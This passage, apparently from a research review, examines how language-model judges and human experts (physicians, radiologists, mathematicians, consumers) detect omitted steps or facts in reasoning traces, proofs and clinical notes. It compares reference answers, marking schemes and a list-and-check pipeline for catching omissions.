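*Theoria* includes a similar safeguard, called a pedantry filter. The judges must list every objection to a step, and the filter overrides their rejection only if all the objections are trivial.

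A gap in a reasoning trace is substantial if the conclusion depends on the missing step and a competent reader could not supply it by routine means. A judge that passes a trace with a smaller gap may have reasonably inferred the missing step, or it may have given credit without checking it. The verdict is the same either way, so we need further evidence to tell which happened.

In the bike problem, the subtraction that DeepSeek-R1 supplied as judge was correct, so its leniency would not harm someone who only wanted to know whether the answer was right. But the judge had no evidence that the student had done the subtraction "internally", so that claim would mislead someone who wanted to know how the student reached 25.

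A more demanding test makes the missing step false, as in the ticket trace for eight people. A judge that fills the gap carefully will pass the trace for twelve people and reject the one for eight, because the second trace is valid only if eight is at least ten. A judge that passes both has given credit for the missing step without checking it.

Another test is to remove the information that would fill the gap, for example by deleting Rule 5 from the logic problem and leaving QwQ-32B's proof unchanged. A judge that had relied on the rule should now reject the step. If a judge still accepts it, that judge is guessing or not checking. Sun and colleagues did something similar by deleting necessary facts from questions, and the three open models in the first table still passed between 27% and 37% of those solutions.

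## How well human evaluators notice omissions

Most of the evaluators described so far were language models, and humans may not share their trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues lean towards this view, because physicians in one experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors. But Park and colleagues' 800 human participants had the most trouble with omissions, just as the models did. Since the 1970s, psychologists have also found that people overlook missing information, though mostly in experiments where nobody had asked them to look for it.

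### Omission neglect

Omission neglect is insensitivity to missing information. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) describes two ways it can happen. People may judge a description as if it were complete, or they may assume that the missing information agrees with what they have read, which resembles gap-filling. A shopper who reads that a pen writes smoothly and has a good grip might never wonder whether the ink smears, or might assume that such a good pen wouldn't smear.

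An early demonstration used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to imagine 100 occasions on which a car failed to start and to estimate how many were due to each cause. One group saw six named causes, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, and a category called "all other problems". Another group saw only three of those causes and the same final category.

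*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) reports that when three causes of failure were removed from a list, participants assigned higher frequencies to the causes that remained. Suppose the removed causes account for 40 failures in 100 and unnamed problems for another 10. Someone who sees the shorter list should then put 50 failures under its final category, "all other problems". Participants could see from that category that other causes existed, but they still didn't allow for the missing ones.

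### Three experiments on incomplete descriptions

People often rate a product as highly after reading a few good things about it as after reading many. To explain this, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues proposed that people with no firm criteria of their own take them from the description, and so overestimate the importance of whatever it mentions.

In the first experiment, 171 students each read one of two versions of a bicycle description, made up of four comments. One version covered cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and the other covered components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds, the researchers took the description away and asked the students to name the four to eight features that matter most in evaluating any bicycle. They then counted how many of these features came from the version the student had read and how many from the other. The students also took a test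 of bicycle knowledge.

| Bicycle knowledge | Students | Features named from the version they read | Features named from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 62 | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High | 18 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

The difference was not statistically significant among the students who knew the most about bicycles, but 18 people are too few to show that expertise removes the effect.

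Ordinary memory could also explain some of the effect, since the students had just read about four of the features. They may also have assumed that a description would mention what matters, as people reasonably do in conversation. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this assumption explains the whole effect, because knowledgeable students should have made it too.

The second experiment tested whether a comparison changes how people judge an incomplete description. All 83 students read about a car with a low price and three good features. Some also read about a second car, at the same price, with six good features that the first description did not mention. On a scale from −4 to +4, students rated the first car at 1.29 when they saw it alone and at 0.66 when they saw both. Students who had seen only one car named its features as important more often than the unmentioned ones, while those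 who had seen both named the two kinds equally often, after adjustment for the number of features of each kind. The fuller description may have drawn attention to what the first one left out, but Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the first car may also have just looked worse beside a car with six advantages.

The third experiment followed the fault-tree design. After reading about three good features of a car, 98 business students divided 100% of importance among the items on a list. The list had either nine features, including the three they had read about, or only those three, and both versions ended with "all other attributes".

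| | Nine-feature list | Three-feature list |
|---|---|---|
| Importance given to the three described features | 34.7% | 80.8% |
| Importance given to everything else | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| Rating of the car, from −4 to +4 | 0.31 | 1.65 |

The importance of the three features should not depend on how many others are on the list, yet it more than doubled when the list was short. Students with the longer list also gave the car a lower rating and considered the information they had less sufficient. (The paper prints the two ratings in reverse order, but its text says that the longer list produced the lower one.)

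Sanbonmatsu and colleagues conclude that people should consider their criteria before they see the evidence. Their third experiment supports a slightly different remedy, because the students read the description first and considered criteria only before rating the car, using a full list supplied by the researchers. The result is good evidence that a list from someone else helps, but it doesn't show that people can protect themselves by writing their own.

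### What makes people more sensitive to missing information

*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* reviews studies in which people noticed omissions more readily when they knew the subject, received a cue that something was missing, or were reminded of the relevant criteria.

It adds good mood to these influences. In its first experiment, 39 students did a word-association task with either pleasant or neutral words and then read about four good features of a pen. Those given pleasant words were less interested in buying the pen, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated four features that the description had not mentioned 0.8 points lower, while the groups' ratings of the mentioned features did not differ significantly. Lower interest is only an indirect sign that someone has noticed a gap. Two later experiments provide more direct evidence,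 since people in a good mood also reported a greater wish for more information.

Research on learning has found a related effect, called the feature-positive effect, in which people learn more easily from the presence of a cue than from its absence. Suppose a learner has to work out which cards win, and winning and losing cards differ only in whether they contain a T. The learner will usually find the rule sooner if the cards with a T win than if the cards without one win, although the two rules are equally simple. Learners therefore have trouble using the missing T even when they have seen everything needed to work out the rule. The effect concerns discovering a rule, though, and someone who already knows that winning cards have no T can easily check each card.

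These experiments show that people often fail to allow for missing information, but they don't show that people detect omissions less often than false statements. None of the product descriptions contained an error, and a favourable rating doesn't mean that the participant judged the description complete. Comparing the two detection rates requires studies in which reviewers looked for both omissions and false statements.

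### Clinicians looking for errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and had physicians review them without the source document beside them. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. They take the similar rates as a sign that the asymmetry is specific to machine judges, but call the comparison indicative only, because the task and texts differed from their own and they did not test any people themselves.

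Equal detection rates this low are also weak evidence that people find errors of omission and commission equally hard to notice. Suppose a busy physician reads 30% of the drafts closely, catches every error in those, and approves the rest after a glance. The physician would catch 30% of each kind of error, even if one kind would be harder to notice in a more demanding text. A study in which reviewers caught most of the errors of commission could more easily reveal a difference.

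In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians, all co-authors, read medical records or consultation transcripts alongside model-written summaries. They highlighted important sentences from the source that the summary had left out, and edited the summary. In the 38 reviews without automated help, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average, but the individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%.

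These rates look less impressive given how many sentences the clinicians highlighted. They marked about 33 per review, and only 15.2% of these were omissions under the reference labels. The reported reading times and dataset averages imply sources of roughly 80 to 90 sentences, so highlighting 33 at random would have found around 40% of the omissions. Some of the apparent false alarms may be cases where the clinicians and GPT-5, the language model that produced the reference labels, differed on what was important. Two clinicians who labelled omissions independently in a separate check did not fully agree with each other either.

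The same clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the summary sentences that the source did not support. This is close to their detection rate for omissions, but the two figures measure different actions. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, so an edit doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer noticed an error.

In other reviews, Bedi and colleagues showed clinicians automated flags on sentences that the summary might have omitted. The clinicians' own highlights then covered 60.3% of the omissions, although the increase was not statistically significant. The paper's headline figure of 79.0% also counts omissions that only the software flagged, so it measures clinicians and software together rather than human detection alone.

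Radiologists have done better on some tests, but the omissions in those tests were easier to notice. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted 64 errors in 50 reports and mixed these with 50 correct ones. The planted omissions included "fracture" where the report should have read "no fracture", and findings that appeared in the body of a report but not in its conclusion. A reader can often catch these by comparing two parts of the report.

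Fox and colleagues report that the twelve radiologists detected 42% to 92% of such omissions, with a mean of 61.8%. Shen and colleagues report that two residents caught 25% and 50% of critical omissions. The 25% is below the range Fox and colleagues give, so the two papers may not have counted the same items. Both residents caught 33% of a mixed group of other errors, such as wrong dates and units. There were too few errors of each type to establish or rule out a difference in detection rates between omissions and other errors.

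| Reviewers | Source available | Omissions caught | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in Biro and colleagues' study | No | About 25–33% | About the same share of objective errors caught |
| Three clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study | Yes | 50.4% | 47% of unsupported sentences changed |
| Two residents in Shen and colleagues' study | Other parts of the same report | 25% and 50% | 33% of miscellaneous errors caught by each |

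Two other studies tested how well physicians detect errors, but neither gives a separate rate for omissions. MEDEC is a collection of clinical texts with physician-labelled errors, all of them substitutions. Two physicians judged whether a text contained an error, with accuracies of 81% and 69%. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports, some containing omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes or left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of all the errors, and less senior colleagues caught 80.0%.

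Careful reviewers can also keep false alarms low. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists looked for errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 4.2 errors per reading when a report had five to seven, and three errors in total across 32 readings of reports with none. Omissions made up 9% of the logged errors, but this is not a detection rate because it depends on how many omissions the reports contained.

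### Readers of proofs

Expertise strongly affects how people read flawed proofs. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes an experiment by Inglis and Alcock (2012), who tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they judged whether arguments were valid. All the mathematicians rejected the arguments with clear mistakes, but the undergraduates rejected them only about half the time. The undergraduates spent more of their time on formulas, while the mathematicians spent more of theirs checking whether each step followed from the one before.

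The mathematicians' way of reading should help evaluators notice omissions such as the missing step 3 in the ticket trace. But Inglis and Alcock tested flawed arguments rather than sound ones with steps deleted, so this is a prediction from their results.

The two groups did not differ significantly on arguments whose validity was debatable. Expertise may therefore help less when readers must judge whether a gap is acceptable. As with model judges, a pass alone doesn't show whether the reader missed the gap or accepted it.

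The closest result for reasoning traces comes from PRMBench, where volunteers found missing conditions no harder to spot than misapplied rules. But those omissions had left false steps in the text.

### Expertise, warning and access to the source

Warnings explain part of the contrast between the consumer experiments and the clinical ones. Nobody told the students that the bicycle or car description might be incomplete, while the clinicians knew their task was to find faults. In an earlier experiment with camera descriptions, which Sanbonmatsu and colleagues cite, people moderated their ratings only when they became aware that important information was missing. But a warning doesn't show people what to look for. The readers of Park and colleagues' traces about moral situations were also looking for errors, and omissions still gave them the most trouble.

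Evaluators can tell what should be present from their own expertise or from the source. An expert knows what a good bicycle, clinical note or proof needs, and a source contains the facts that a summary might have left out. This could explain why omissions were hard to find in traces about moral situations, which have no agreed list of relevant considerations, and less of a problem in radiology reports, where readers had both training and another part of the report to compare against.

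Access to the source does not explain everything. Bedi and colleagues' clinicians had medical training, instructions to look for omissions and the source beside them, yet one of them found only a fifth of the omissions. A reviewer with the source must still decide which of its sentences matter and then search the summary for each one. The average was higher in that study than in Biro and colleagues', but we cannot attribute the difference to the source because the reviewers, texts and tasks all differed.

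A direct test would give the same reviewers texts with omissions and texts with equally serious errors of commission, vary whether they had the source, and include intact texts to measure false alarms. None of these studies did all of this. Fox and colleagues used matched texts and measured false alarms but tested only models. Park and colleagues tested both people and models on the same traces, and their results are the best reason to doubt that the asymmetry is unique to machines.

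## What a reference answer fixes and what it does not

The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study had the source text beside them and still missed about half of the omissions. Evaluators use three kinds of reference: source texts, worked solutions and marking schemes. With any of these, they can check for omissions by taking each item in the reference, looking for it in the text being evaluated and reporting it if it isn't there. AbsenceBench showed that models can fail even at this comparison, although they don't have to think of the missing item themselves.

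The three kinds of reference differ in how much they leave the evaluator to decide. A source text, such as a medical record, contains the facts a summary could include, but many of them don't belong in it. A worked solution shows one complete argument, but not which steps a reader could do without. A marking scheme lists the results that earn credit and can also set the penalty for an omission. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* includes such a scheme for a seven-point problem about the roots of a polynomial. A proof can get at most 6 points if it never justifies its opening simplification, and at most 3 if it stops after the second of four main steps.

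### Grading proofs with and without a reference

In the same study, six judges graded 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems. Experts had already scored the proofs from 0 to 7. Each judge graded with no reference, with a worked solution, with a marking scheme, and with both. Each cell below gives the judge's average error in points, followed by its average difference from the expert score. A plus sign means the judge was too generous.

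| Judge | No reference | Worked solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 / +0.92 | 1.33 / +0.48 | 1.07 / −0.38 | 0.96 / −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 / +1.03 | 1.40 / +0.80 | 1.02 / −0.18 | 1.06 / +0.30 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 / +1.57 | 1.50 / +0.95 | 1.23 / +0.31 | 1.37 / +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 / +1.50 | 1.91 / +1.29 | 1.14 / +0.15 | 1.34 / +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 / +2.58 | 2.74 / +2.45 | 1.30 / +0.42 | 1.36 / +0.73 |
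| GPT-4o | 3.00 / +2.61 | 2.37 / +1.89 | 1.83 / +1.00 | 2.20 / +1.82 |

Every judge was too generous without a reference. A worked solution helped, though it made little difference to DeepSeek-R1, and a marking scheme helped much more. When given both, every judge was more generous than with the scheme alone, and five of the six were less accurate.

The reference mattered most for weak proofs, which o3 scored far too generously without one. For proofs worth 5 to 7 points, o3 gave 0.8 points more with the reference than without. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of judging how far a proof has progressed without a reference. However, a proof can be weak because it is wrong or because it is unfinished, and the researchers do not report a separate figure for omissions.

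Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, found a similar pattern when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded olympiad solutions without a reference. The model over-scored solutions worth 0 to 4 points and tended to credit incomplete outlines. They point out that a judge may be able to solve the problem by its own method and still fail to identify what the submitted method lacks.

A marking scheme may help partly by revealing how these particular experts graded, because they had used the same schemes. When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its scores agreed less well with the experts'.

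### Valid solutions that take another route

A worked solution lists the steps of one route. The ticket problem has another, which discounts the price of a single ticket first:

1. Twelve is at least ten, so the discount applies.
2. 12 × 0.75 = 9.
3. 9 × 12 = 108.
4. 108 + 6 = 114.

This solution is complete, but only its first and last steps appear in the original four-step trace. A judge that compares the two line by line would give it a recall of 2/4. The original trace with step 3 deleted would get 3/4, so the judge would rank an incomplete solution above a complete one.

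Sometimes no step appears in every valid proof. In an example from Wu and colleagues, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. The PIN and fingerprint proofs share one premise, but the escort proof shares none with either, so it would have a recall of 0 against a reference that used the PIN. Each problem in their benchmark has between 2 and 19 valid proofs.

In that study, the formal method agreed with human annotators more often than the language-model judges did, even though only the judges had a reference. This shows that an evaluator can check a proof well by testing whether each step follows from its premises, whichever route the proof takes. It doesn't show that the reference made the judges worse, because they always had one.

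In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to grade a five-part proof question in a university course. The grader had the instructor's solution and a marking scheme, and it sometimes marked students down for taking a substantially different approach from the instructor's. It agreed with graduate assistants on 67% of decisions about solution quality, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 87%. The researchers do not report how many of the disagreements came from alternative approaches.

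Instructions can reduce this problem. *QEDBENCH* told its human graders to give full credit to any complete proof, even if its method differed from the reference. In the six-judge study, o3 was most accurate when the prompt allowed equivalent steps. Its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.10 points under a prompt that required it to penalise any departure from the scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had been too generous, became more accurate under the strict prompt. A strict prompt may therefore improve average accuracy while still treating unusual solutions unfairly.

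Another remedy is to collect several references. Mahdavi and colleagues gathered solutions from an online mathematics forum and had a model group them by similarity. The model then chose the group closest to the submitted solution, built a marking scheme from it and graded against that scheme. They report that this agreed with human graders better than grading in one step without references. The method needs at least one collected solution that takes the same approach as the submission. It also treats any contradiction with the reference as an error in the submission, so a correct solution could lose marks because of a mistake in the reference.

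A marking scheme can also list results instead of steps. For the tickets, it might require a derivation of the discounted total, $108, which both routes include. The judge must check for the derivation and not just the number. The original trace without step 3 still contains 108, because step 4 adds the delivery charge to it.

### Matching the wording and missing the gap

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that some judges make this mistake. They took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad and introduced errors, most often logical gaps, that should lose specific points under the marking scheme. Judges graded the resulting 48 solutions either with no reference or with both a worked solution and the scheme.

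The table shows results for five of the judges. The agreement scores are quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large differences more heavily. Two human experts reached 0.76.

| Judge | Agreement, no reference | Agreement, with reference | Average difference from expert score, no reference | Average difference, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
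| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.63 | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.60 | +0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 | −0.15 | +1.90 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +1.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | +1.04 | +2.91 |

The researchers ran 14 judges both with and without the reference answer, counting a model's reasoning and non-reasoning versions as two judges. Ten agreed more closely with the experts when they had the reference, and four agreed less closely. Thirteen of the 14 gave higher scores with it.

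In one case, the experts gave a proof 1 point out of 7. Without a reference, GPT-5 Mini wrote that the proof "never justified" a crucial equivalence and gave it 2.94 points on average. With the reference, it called the same proof "correct and complete" and gave it 7 points in all 16 attempts.

Ospanov and colleagues argue that weaker judges grade each line of the marking scheme separately by looking for familiar terms. A proof that mentions the right theorem then gets the points for it, even if using the theorem depends on an earlier step that failed. They chose the cases they published for their large score differences, so most differences were smaller.

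These results seem to contradict the six-judge study, where references made every judge less generous. The way the proofs were made may explain the difference. Ospanov and colleagues made theirs by damaging correct solutions, so even a badly flawed proof could share much of its wording with the reference. The six-judge study used proofs that models had written from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. But an inspection of errors by that study's best grader found that it sometimes rewarded solutions that mirrored the marking scheme even when their central claims were false.

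### Whether judges repair an incomplete reference

A reference can itself omit items, as the model-written answer keys in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* did. A text that leaves out the same items will then get full recall unless the judge notices that the reference is incomplete.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a document a newer one has replaced. The test used the official index of internet standards, which records these replacements. Each question asked which document specified a certain technology on a certain date, and the answer under review cited one that had already been replaced. The judge saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, with any sentence announcing the replacement removed from the abstracts. In most conditions it also saw a line from the record about the cited document. The judge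 was counted as catching the error only if it gave the replacement as the reason.

With an intact record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as a simple lookup. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it described those older documents as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations to these documents each judge caught.

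| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record. Gemini could identify almost all of the replacements from the documents, but with the damaged record it passed 23 of the 24 answers without objection. The drop recurred when the researchers removed a second random selection of replacements, and when the record said only that no replacement was recorded, which was true. An incomplete reference can therefore hide an error that the judge would otherwise have caught, even if nothing in the reference is false.

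With the warning, three judges again caught most of the errors they had been missing, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of 48 correct answers that cited an older document which a newer one had updated but not replaced. It had also flagged 8 when given only the documents, but none when given the damaged record without a warning. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges went back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the record.

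Trusting the record was reasonable when nothing suggested that it was incomplete. The reply format also hid some of what the judges had noticed. When the judges were given an option to report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations and the other judges for three at most. The experiment covers only one collection of documents, and judges might treat an incomplete worked solution differently.

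A reference can also contain an error, and some judges then do not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. On science questions with randomly chosen wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5 mostly did as instructed, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.3%.

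Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge overrules the reference, because the task was to follow it, but someone who wanted to know the truth might welcome the overruling. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they can't show that judges notice false entries in a reference more readily than missing ones. Together they do show that judges don't reliably repair a reference. A judge may follow a faulty reference or reject a correct one that conflicts with its own mistaken belief.

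### Problems without a reference

A new theorem has no worked solution to use as a reference, and Ospanov and colleagues note that writing a good marking scheme without one is an unsolved problem. One workaround is for the judge to answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this made judges better at identifying incorrect answers when their own answer was right. They did worse when their own answer was wrong, because they penalised correct answers.

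The same weakness should apply to missing steps. If a judge writes its own solution without checking whether eight people qualify for the group discount, it will not notice when a trace also leaves out that check.

### Checking the reference first

A reference answer is most useful when it covers the route the trace takes and shows which steps the argument needs. The judge must also be able to tell whether the trace derives a result or only mentions it. Marking schemes did best in the six-judge study, but they need checking too, because experts considered only about 85% of the model-generated ones reasonable and high-quality.

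Grading solutions of known quality is a simple check on both the reference and the judge. In the ticket problem, the solution that discounts the single price should get full marks, and the original trace without step 3 should not. If the first loses marks, the reference is too narrow or the judge is applying it too literally. If the second gets full marks, the scheme may not require the derivation, or the judge may be accepting the number 108 in its place.

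Another check is to have several people solve the problem independently before they see the reference, then compare their solutions with it. If they all include a step that the reference lacks, the reference is probably missing that step. A step found only in the reference may be specific to one way of solving the problem. The reference may still be incomplete even if every solution agrees with it, because everyone may have overlooked the same condition.

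Shah and colleagues recommend testing how much a judge depends on the reference by removing known entries from it and comparing the judge's performance on those items with the intact and damaged versions. If the judge catches only what a lookup in the reference would catch, it will miss whatever the reference omits. Warning the judge or letting it report conflicts may help, but the test should also include correct answers, to measure how many false alarms this adds.

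## Listing the required facts or steps and checking each one

An evaluator without a trustworthy reference can sometimes make its own list of what a text should contain. Fox and colleagues tested this on clinical notes, which AI scribes now write from recorded consultations. Their judges could make the list from the transcript of each consultation.

Clinicians' own notes would have been a poor reference. A model compared 98 of them, from two public collections, with the transcripts and found at least one clinically important discrepancy in every note. The averages were 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Just over half of all the discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. Because the audit used only one model, which applied a strict standard, and the notes in the first collection were brief by design, the number of discrepancies per note is more informative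 than the fact that every note had one.

### Clinical notes with one planted error

Fox and colleagues instead had models list the facts in each transcript, check the list and repair the clinician's note to match it. They then made 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and a copy containing one planted error. The main test set has 293 pairs with an omission, 202 with a commission, and 112 repaired notes for measuring false alarms. Of the omission pairs, 150 remove the fact entirely, 86 leave a fragment of it, and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

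The researchers tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model. The judge checked either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports the note) or both faithfulness and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers used either one reply or a combination of eight.

| What the judge checks | Reply | Replies | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
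|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
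| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design was much better at ranking notes below their clean versions when the notes contained errors of commission than when they contained omissions. The top half of the table is weak evidence of a blind spot, because those judges had no instruction to look for missing information. But the four judges with that instruction still reached only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

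The restated facts also lower the omission figures, since an evaluator has little reason to flag a note that still contains the fact. But even when the fact was completely absent, the best design reached only 0.69. When the researchers reran two of the designs with a Gemini model, it again scored lower on omissions (0.55 and 0.68) than on commissions (0.95 and 0.96).

### Changing how the judge is asked

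Most changes to the judge raised or lowered detection and false alarms together. Asking a yes-or-no judge to check completeness as well as faithfulness raised detection from about 10% to 40%, but it also raised false alarms from 9% to 32%. Switching from verdicts to scores lowered both. Combining eight replies slightly improved paired discrimination, but it didn't make any design usable on single notes.

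A similar shift occurred with errors of commission. On medical texts from MEDEC, adding a completeness requirement to the prompt raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8% and false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. The AUC only rose from 0.800 to 0.811, so the judge flagged more texts but was hardly better at distinguishing texts with errors from those without.

Fox and colleagues tested changes to the prompt of a judge they already used in production, which included an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting this instruction did not improve detection, which went from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but paired discrimination on omissions was still only 0.556. False alarms stayed at 12.1% in all three versions.

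The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the judge's mistakes. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 new ones. Another, for the best of the eight designs, gained 0.4 points on new consultations, far less than the variation between runs.

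In all these tests, the judge had to answer without reasoning first. One of GEPA's prompts told the judge to take a mental inventory of the important facts in the transcript and then look for them in the note, but the judge had no chance to do this before answering.

### The list-and-check pipeline

Fox and colleagues then built a system that makes the list and the checks separate tasks:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
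2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, leaving about 38, and grades each one as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge reads the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. Another call looks again for the facts marked absent. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting a passage that a program then finds in the note.
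5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The grades depend on a written standard. When two models graded the same details without one, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). A different pair, given written definitions and examples, reached 0.66. A fact is critical if getting it wrong could plausibly change what a clinician does or create a safety risk, as with a missing drug allergy.

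The researchers compared this pipeline with GEPA's inventory prompt, which they now ran with reasoning turned on. That method flags any note that scores below 10.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with restated facts flagged | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
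| Paired discrimination, commissions | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost | $0.45 per note | $0.046 per run |

The detection and false-alarm figures for the single prompt come from majority verdicts over three runs. Individual runs caught slightly more omissions (38.6% to 41.0%), with false alarms of 6.2% to 9.8%. Both methods caught far more omissions than the best of the eight original designs, which caught 8.3% with 6.5% false alarms, but they still missed most of them.

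The pipeline costs more than the single prompt, but its flags are more useful. They identify what is missing, such as a clindamycin allergy, and a clinician can check that in seconds. The single prompt gives only a low score, so the clinician has to reread the note.

### Why an average hides a missing fact

The pipeline's flagging rule matters as much as its verdicts. A note that should contain 38 facts but omits one has a coverage of 37/38, or 0.974, which would look excellent even if the missing fact were a drug allergy. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929, a small difference compared with the normal variation between notes.

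Fox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the same verdicts on 131 notes with omissions. A threshold on average coverage, set to flag 2.1% of clean notes, caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% with the same false-alarm rate. They devised this second rule after seeing the verdicts on these notes, which could have inflated its result. But on the 162 omission pairs that had played no part in choosing the rule, it detected 27.8%.

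The label "critical" is less reliable than these figures suggest. A physician regraded ten of the facts that had triggered flags and at first called only one critical. After discussing the context, the physician agreed that six were. All ten were clinically relevant, but a stricter grader would have produced fewer flags.

### Separating the list from the verdicts

A list could help simply by telling the judge what to look for. To test this, the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score. The next table compares this setup with other prompts on the same 131 omission pairs. The last row shows a simpler pipeline that lists and checks facts without grading them.

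| Method | Paired discrimination, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Hand-written omission prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| GEPA's inventory prompt, one score | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Plain prompt plus the list, one score | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Separate verdict on each listed fact | 0.786 | – |

Without reasoning, adding the list raised the plain prompt's score by 0.064, and adding separate verdicts raised it by another 0.152. Fox and colleagues therefore attribute about a third of the improvement to the list and the rest to the verdicts. The split is approximate because the score with the list comes from one run, and the plain prompt's scores ranged from 0.508 to 0.603 across three runs.

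Reasoning helped some prompts a lot but barely helped the hand-written one. It also raised scores on errors of commission, so it did not remove the asymmetry.

The table weakens Fox and colleagues' claim that the inventory prompt is a second, independent discovery that listing facts restores detection. With reasoning on, the inventory prompt scored 0.669 and the plain prompt scored 0.670, so the instruction to take an inventory may add nothing beyond the extra reasoning. The inventory prompt stood out for giving nearly all clean notes a perfect 10, which made a usable threshold possible. The researchers did not test whether the plain prompt would do the same with reasoning on.

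Using a different model can also close much of the gap. With the Gemini judge, one plain prompt caught 16.5% of omissions on this smaller set, compared with 22.1% for the pipeline, both with 2.1% false alarms. The pipeline still scored higher on paired discrimination, 0.824 to 0.668.

### Splitting criteria and listing facts

Dividing a judgement into parts helps only when the parts are specific facts. G-Eval, a widely used method, scores a text on several named qualities, but each score is still an open-ended judgement of the whole text. It reached a paired discrimination of 0.568 on omissions, no better than the ordinary judges. A checklist of about 25 items written from the transcript reached 0.647. A deliberately simple method that checked about 62 facts reached 0.817 on its coverage score.

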